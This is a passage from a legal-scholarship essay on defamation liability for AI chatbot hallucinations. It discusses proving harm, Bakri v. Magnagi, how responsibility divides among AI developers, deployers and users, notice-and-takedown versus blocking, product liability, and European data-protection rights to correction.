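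Lavi's test of reasonable care in *Targeting Children*, which weighs costs against benefits, is closer to Volokh's approach. But the test concerned recommendations to children, so applying it to hallucinations is an inference.

### Proving harm

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Because he had not requested a retraction, he could not claim punitive damages either. A court can sometimes presume harm without proof, but Cason held that Walters would have had to show actual malice for that, since the accusation concerned a matter of public interest.

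Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications* that most states let libel claimants sue without proving financial loss. The First Amendment limits this rule when a private individual sues over a matter of public concern and proves only negligence. That claimant must show damage to reputation and a resulting financial loss or emotional distress. Nora Feld, the invented dentist from the Section 230 examples, might have to prove such harm if a court considered a dentist's fitness to practise a matter of public concern.

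In *The First Stab Theory* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh considers the argument that AI companies should be immune because their programs only give users a starting point for research. He calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, but rejects it because many users stop at the first answer. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice will choose another doctor. The patient risks little by not checking, but many such decisions could ruin the doctor.

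The same example shows how hard it can be to prove harm. Feld would never hear from the patients who went elsewhere. Volokh suggests obtaining a company's search logs to find out how many people received the accusation, but the logs would not show why someone didn't book an appointment. Volokh also notes that in most states the original publisher can be liable for foreseeable repetition by others.

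The tort scholar John Goldberg raises this difficulty in a review of Volokh's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. He finds most of the analysis persuasive but thinks companies have less to fear than Volokh supposes. A job applicant who can prove that an employer rejected them over a hallucination has a strong claim, but someone who learns from a friend that a chatbot will produce a false accusation about them, and doesn't know who else has seen it, will struggle to prove causation and damages. Goldberg agrees that disclaimers do not defeat liability outright, but expects them to make judges and some juries sceptical about harm. A draft of the next Restatement would also replace presumed damages with nominal ones. Goldberg adds that Congress may well protect AI companies if they start losing lawsuits, and he thinks it more reasonable to fear too little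 liability than too much.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is closer to Goldberg's job applicant. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, former customers said they had backed out after Google searches showed that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and Google then moved the case to federal court, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). No court appears to have ruled on the merits. Wolf River's former customers could testify that they read the statement and cancelled because of it, which is evidence that Walters lacked.

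Starbuck has so far relied on emotional distress, including fear of attacks on his family. Adams held that this was enough for the case to proceed even under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume damages. English law is stricter, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires the claimant to show serious harm to reputation. On the media law blog Inforrm, Tedone doubts that a claimant could do so if the statement's only reader did not believe it.

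In *Targeting Children*, Lavi proposes reducing damages according to the likelihood of causation. This could help with Goldberg's problem if courts extended it from cases about injured children to defamation cases. Feld would still have to prove that she had lost patients.

The removal tools that Lavi proposed in *Publish, Share, Re-Tweet, and Repeat* address the lasting harm that copies do. They might remove screenshots and posts that users had already shared, which Volokh's filter would not do. But they could not stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation to the next person who asked, so that would require the filter.

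## How responsibility divides among developers, deployers and users

A false statement often does most of its damage after someone other than its author spreads it. In Bakri v. Magnagi (2022), the Israeli Supreme Court held a film director liable for a YouTube upload, although nobody could show that he had uploaded the video. Lavi criticises that ruling in *Eternal Accountability?* and proposes a different way to divide responsibility among the author, the platform and whoever spreads the statement.

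### Bakri v. Magnagi

Mohammad Bakri made *Jenin, Jenin* after the Israeli army fought in the Jenin refugee camp in April 2002. In one scene, an old man describes soldiers looting his home while the film shows Nissim Magnagi, an Israeli soldier, for four seconds. According to Lavi, the looting never happened. A group of other soldiers had already lost a suit over the film because it defamed the troops collectively, and Israeli law does not let individuals sue for that. Magnagi, who first saw the film in 2015, could show that it identified him personally.

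By then the film had been screened four more times between 2010 and 2012, all with Bakri's consent, and someone had put it on YouTube. A district court awarded Magnagi 175,000 shekels, banned screenings in Israel and ordered copies confiscated. It made no order against YouTube because Magnagi had not first complained to the company and given it a chance to respond.

All three Supreme Court judges agreed that the film defamed Magnagi, and two of them also held Bakri liable for the upload. Justice Stein reasoned that Bakri had released the film and, although he held the rights, never demanded its removal from YouTube. Justice Mintz thought that anyone who releases a film today should expect it to reach the internet. Justice Amit disagreed about the upload because Bakri had not known of it or agreed to it. In his view, the likelihood that a film will spread should affect only the amount of damages,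 and he would have reduced the award to 100,000 shekels. After the ruling, Ynetnews' *Top court upholds ban on screening of documentary 'Jenin Jenin' in Israel* reported that the film was still available on YouTube.

### Who should deal with later copies

Lavi accepts that Bakri should be liable for his own screenings but not for the upload. A publisher can sometimes delete a post along with its shares, as on Facebook, but usually can't control what strangers upload elsewhere. If the original publisher were liable for those uploads, an anonymous user could keep reposting the film and the publisher would never be free of lawsuits. Lavi expects people who fear this to avoid controversial but lawful statements. In the English abstract, Lavi writes that the publisher is not "the most effective cost avoider", meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

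Justice Stein argued that if the law treats defamation as a single event, a publisher who has paid once has no reason to remove the statement. Lavi would make publishers pay again whenever they themselves revive it. Israeli law allows only one award of damages without proof of harm for "the same defamation". In a 2022 case about a student's posts accusing a lecturer of sexual harassment, the Supreme Court held that judges should distinguish one defamation from another by the content, the time that has passed, and the audience and platform. The lecturer received three awards for four publications. If a chatbot told a hundred users about the same invented conviction in one week, whoever is liable might well owe only one such award under this test, since the content and timing match. This is an inference, though, and the hundred separate readers count against it.

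Lavi wants platforms to remove the copies, because they are able to and have built tools for it. Victims could add a platform to the lawsuit, and the judge could then order removal even if it was too late to sue the publisher. This would have filled the gap in Magnagi's case. Without a lawsuit, victims would rely on notice and takedown, which Lavi wants the Israeli parliament to enact. Lavi prefers it to a negligence rule, under which nobody could be sure what care is reasonable on a service that carries so much speech.

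Israeli courts have already applied notice and takedown to search engines. In Savir v. Bar-Noy, an appeal court held in 2015 that Google must remove a defamatory search result when nobody disputes that it is wrong, but may wait for a court order when there is real doubt. Google had to pay damages for keeping an obviously false result.

A platform that removes the statement in time owes nothing, so the victim needs compensation from someone else. Lavi would make the person who uploaded it again pay, and would let courts identify that person if necessary. *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?* treats suits against the platform and suits against the anonymous speaker as parts of one decision, since the law can allow either or both. Suing the platform may require a change in the substantive law, while suing the speaker requires a procedure for identifying them.

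Israel still has no such procedure. Calcalist, an Israeli financial newspaper, reports that courts have nonetheless repeatedly ordered disclosure since the Supreme Court's Mor ruling of 2010, particularly in defamation cases. The main objection is that people with good reasons to stay anonymous will stop speaking. Michael Birnhack, an Israeli law professor, argued in 2010 that anonymity deserves protection as part of both free expression and the constitutional right to privacy. Lavi accepts that courts must balance these interests, but thinks the balance has shifted because online defamation now spreads so easily.

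### Programs that publish on their own

AI is another reason Lavi wants an unmasking procedure. Lavi warns that chatbots, digital assistants and language models such as ChatGPT can publish and spread defamation without a human deciding each step, and can cause serious harm without accountability. Readers often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a post, so Lavi argues that the procedure should cover all anonymous wrongdoers. Lavi also proposes duties to disclose when an AI system has published or distributed something.

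Unmasking works best when a person is hiding behind an account. If an account that accuses a dentist of fraud turns out to be a program, the dentist needs to know who runs it. Unmasking adds little with a branded chatbot, because the victim already knows which company runs it.

Lavi also argues that machine speech should get less protection than human speech, because the reasons for protecting human expression apply to it less strongly. Volokh would give AI output as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*, even though a program isn't expressing itself. They differ less on defamation than this suggests, since people can sue the *New York Times* for libel too. But if courts gave AI output less protection, they might not require public figures to prove actual malice, and a politician could then win by proving that the company had been careless. Lavi does not draw that conclusion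 in discussing machine speech, and American courts would be unlikely to accept it soon.

### A false answer and a screenshot

Suppose a search company builds its AI summaries on a model it licenses from a developer. A user looks up Nora Feld, the invented dentist, and reads that a court convicted her of insurance fraud. The summary cites the newspaper report in which she was only a witness. The user posts a screenshot in a neighbourhood group on a social network and tells people to avoid her. Lavi has not written about a chain like this, so what follows extends the argument about Bakri by inference.

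The developer could train the model to confuse witnesses with defendants less often, which would help every product that uses it. But the developer never saw the search or the newspaper report, and training could not guarantee that the model would avoid this particular mistake. The search company, as deployer, had the report and the draft summary at the same time and could have had a program compare them. It also receives the complaints, keeps the logs and decides what appears on the screen. For an error like this one, the search company could probably have prevented the harm most easily.

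Lavi's 2017 proposal to tie liability to context supports the same conclusion, because the summary turned a report about someone else's crime into an accusation against Feld.

The division of responsibility changes if the deployer is a small business that has added a bought-in chatbot to its website. The business may be able to do little more than write instructions for the model or switch it off, while the developer could supply a checking tool to all its customers. The division also changes if the model invents a criminal conviction without any source. The deployer then has nothing to check the claim against, although it could withhold accusations that have no source. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) ask whether model creators and deployers face enough liability to make them invest in safety. If only deployers were liable, developers would feel that pressure mainly through their contracts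 with deployers.

The user could have found the mistake in a minute by opening the newspaper report. Checking it is the easiest way to prevent the post, but it does not help the next person who searches for Feld. The user also cannot easily retrieve the screenshot once others have copied it. The social network can, and under Lavi's approach it should remove the post when Feld complains.

By the same reasoning, the search company would be liable for its answer but not for the user's post. It wrote the summary, so its position resembles Bakri's more than YouTube's. In Amnon Yitzhak v. Google (2025), which the law firm Afik & Co. has published in English, an Israeli court held that a company does not become a publisher under the country's defamation statute by refusing to remove something. Publication requires a positive act, and writing a summary seems to be one.

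The majority in Bakri would presumably hold the search company liable for the post as well if the company could foresee screenshots and did not try to have this one removed. Lavi's objection to such liability is strong for the screenshot, because the company can't delete it from someone else's account. But unlike Bakri, whose film was finished, the company keeps producing summaries, so someone who doubts the screenshot may search for Feld and read the same accusation again. That is a new publication by the company itself, and Lavi's argument does not protect the company from liability for it.

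### The user who shares the answer

Tenzer argues that people who spread false AI output help keep defamation claims viable, because their conduct gives claimants a human to sue. English law is strict about republication, and Flascher (2023) warns in *AI hallucinations* that someone who republishes a chatbot's false statement makes a new publication of their own. Flascher advises companies to adopt rules on how staff use such tools. Walters v. OpenAI did not test the point, because the journalist never published ChatGPT's output.

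Section 230 may be the main obstacle to Tenzer's approach in the United States, because it protects users as well as companies. If the search company provided the false summary, a person who posts it unchanged is passing on information from "another" provider, like the woman in Barrett v. Rosenthal who reposted someone else's article. So arguing that the company provided the summary, which removes the company's immunity, could strengthen the user's claim to immunity. The user could still be liable for adding that Feld stole from her patients, or for steering the chatbot into the accusation. Courts would have to decide how much prompting makes a user partly responsible for an answer.

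Lavi's 2020 proposal to go easier on people who merely press a share button fits the neighbours who then press "share" better than it fits this user, even though Feld can trace the answer back to the search company. The user looks more like a first publisher than someone passing on a public post, because the summary had appeared on only one screen before the user took it to a whole neighbourhood.

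Because platforms use social cues that encourage people to share quickly, Lavi's 2021 article on sharing also proposed design changes, known as nudges, to make people stop and think before sharing. A search company could borrow the idea by asking users to open the source before they copy a summary that accuses a named person of a crime. Many users would ignore the request, but it would be a small burden and wouldn't remove any lawful speech.

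Deliberate fakes need other measures. In their 2026 article on deepfakes in financial markets, Jabotinsky and Lavi reject a single rule for all deepfakes. For those on social media, they want better content moderation that still respects free speech. For scams aimed at particular people, they propose security standards and ways to verify who is speaking. Verification would help a bank that receives a transfer request in a cloned voice, but it would not help Feld, because the summary did come from the search company. If someone had instead forged a screenshot of a summary that never existed, the company could use its logs to show that it was fake, and the forger should pay.

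### Takedown compared with blocking

Lavi's notice and takedown and Volokh's notice and blocking both begin with a complaint. Takedown removes a particular post or link that already exists, while blocking applies to answers the program has not yet written. A chatbot's answer may exist only in the user's private history, so there is often no public copy to take down.

Takedown and blocking can both fail because the accusation can return. Another user can upload a statement again after it is taken down, which is why Lavi proposed tools for removing every copy. A blocked accusation may return in other words. The Israeli bill on notice and takedown did not require platforms to filter content automatically. Blocking does filter automatically, but it checks only the company's own output.

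Neither procedure is mainly meant to compensate the victim. Under Lavi's scheme, a platform that promptly takes down a post after a complaint owes nothing, while one that ignores the complaint may have to pay, as Google did in Savir. An AI company that promptly blocks a defamatory answer would likewise avoid liability for knowing or reckless falsehood. For harm done before the complaint, Lavi looks to the person who posted the content for payment, but a chatbot's answer has no such person. A private individual in America could still sue the company for negligence, which Volokh would allow in some cases, but a public figure would probably get nothing.

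The case for applying notice and takedown to chatbots is weakest where it treats the company as only indirectly responsible. Lavi would limit a platform's liability because it contributes only indirectly to someone else's wrong. But Lavi also recognises that a company can be directly liable for its own carelessness, such as designing an app that encourages dangerous behaviour. A company whose program writes the accusation seems closer to this second kind of case. If so, removing the answer after a complaint would limit future harm but would not excuse a careless design.

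### Suing over a defective product

Nina Brown takes the design argument further in *Bots Behaving Badly*, which Margot Kaminski reviewed for Jotwell in 2024. Liability for defamation depends on the publisher's state of mind, and Brown thinks developers will almost never have the required intent. She would therefore treat a chatbot as a product and ask whether its design made defamatory statements likely. For example, the developer might have trained it on data full of falsehoods, favoured sensational answers over accurate ones, done too little to reduce hallucinations or failed to test it. Product liability does not usually cover purely financial losses, but Brown does not see that as a barrier.

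This approach would bring the developer back into Feld's case, since she could ask what the developer knew about the model's tendency to mix up people in news reports. It would also let her sue before anyone had complained. Volokh uses defective design too, but as an analogy within negligence law.

Kaminski doubts that the Supreme Court would accept Brown's approach. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind because people who fear liability may hold back lawful speech. Brown's approach could let a public figure avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a product. Kaminski sees some room for the approach in the Court's reasoning but wishes Brown had addressed the problem. The approach seems more promising for private individuals like Feld, who generally need to prove only negligence. Holding a careful developer liable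 simply because its model made a mistake would still conflict with the constitutional ban on liability without fault.

### Correction and erasure

European data protection law lets people demand that organisations correct or erase inaccurate information about them. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, argue that these rights may protect people better than libel law, which differs between countries and focuses on damages rather than preventing further false statements. A victim using these rights would not need to prove actual malice or find a customer who had read the accusation.

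Lavi already connects data protection with defamation. *Eternal Accountability?* discusses Google Spain (2014), in which the EU's highest court required Google to remove an outdated article from the results for a man's name. The article stayed online. Lavi uses the European right to be forgotten to support removal orders in Israel after the time for suing has passed. Israeli rules also require organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, with exceptions such as the public's right to know. The rules first covered data from Europe and since January 2025 have in practice covered Israeli residents' data too.

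A language model has no separate entry for each person that could be removed the way a search engine removes a link. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of two of his children, mixing the invented crime with true details about his family. By then ChatGPT had gained web search and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. It asked the authority to order the information deleted and impose a fine.

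If correction means only that ChatGPT must stop making the accusation, a filter may be enough, which is close to notice and blocking. If it means changing the model itself, the developer has to make the change, and a deployer that licenses the model may be unable to comply alone. Binns and Edwards note that researchers are still studying whether changing the model this way is technically feasible. They also point out the limits of remedies that individuals must pursue themselves. Feld can't ask for a correction until she learns what the summary said about her, and by then the neighbours may have found another dentist.
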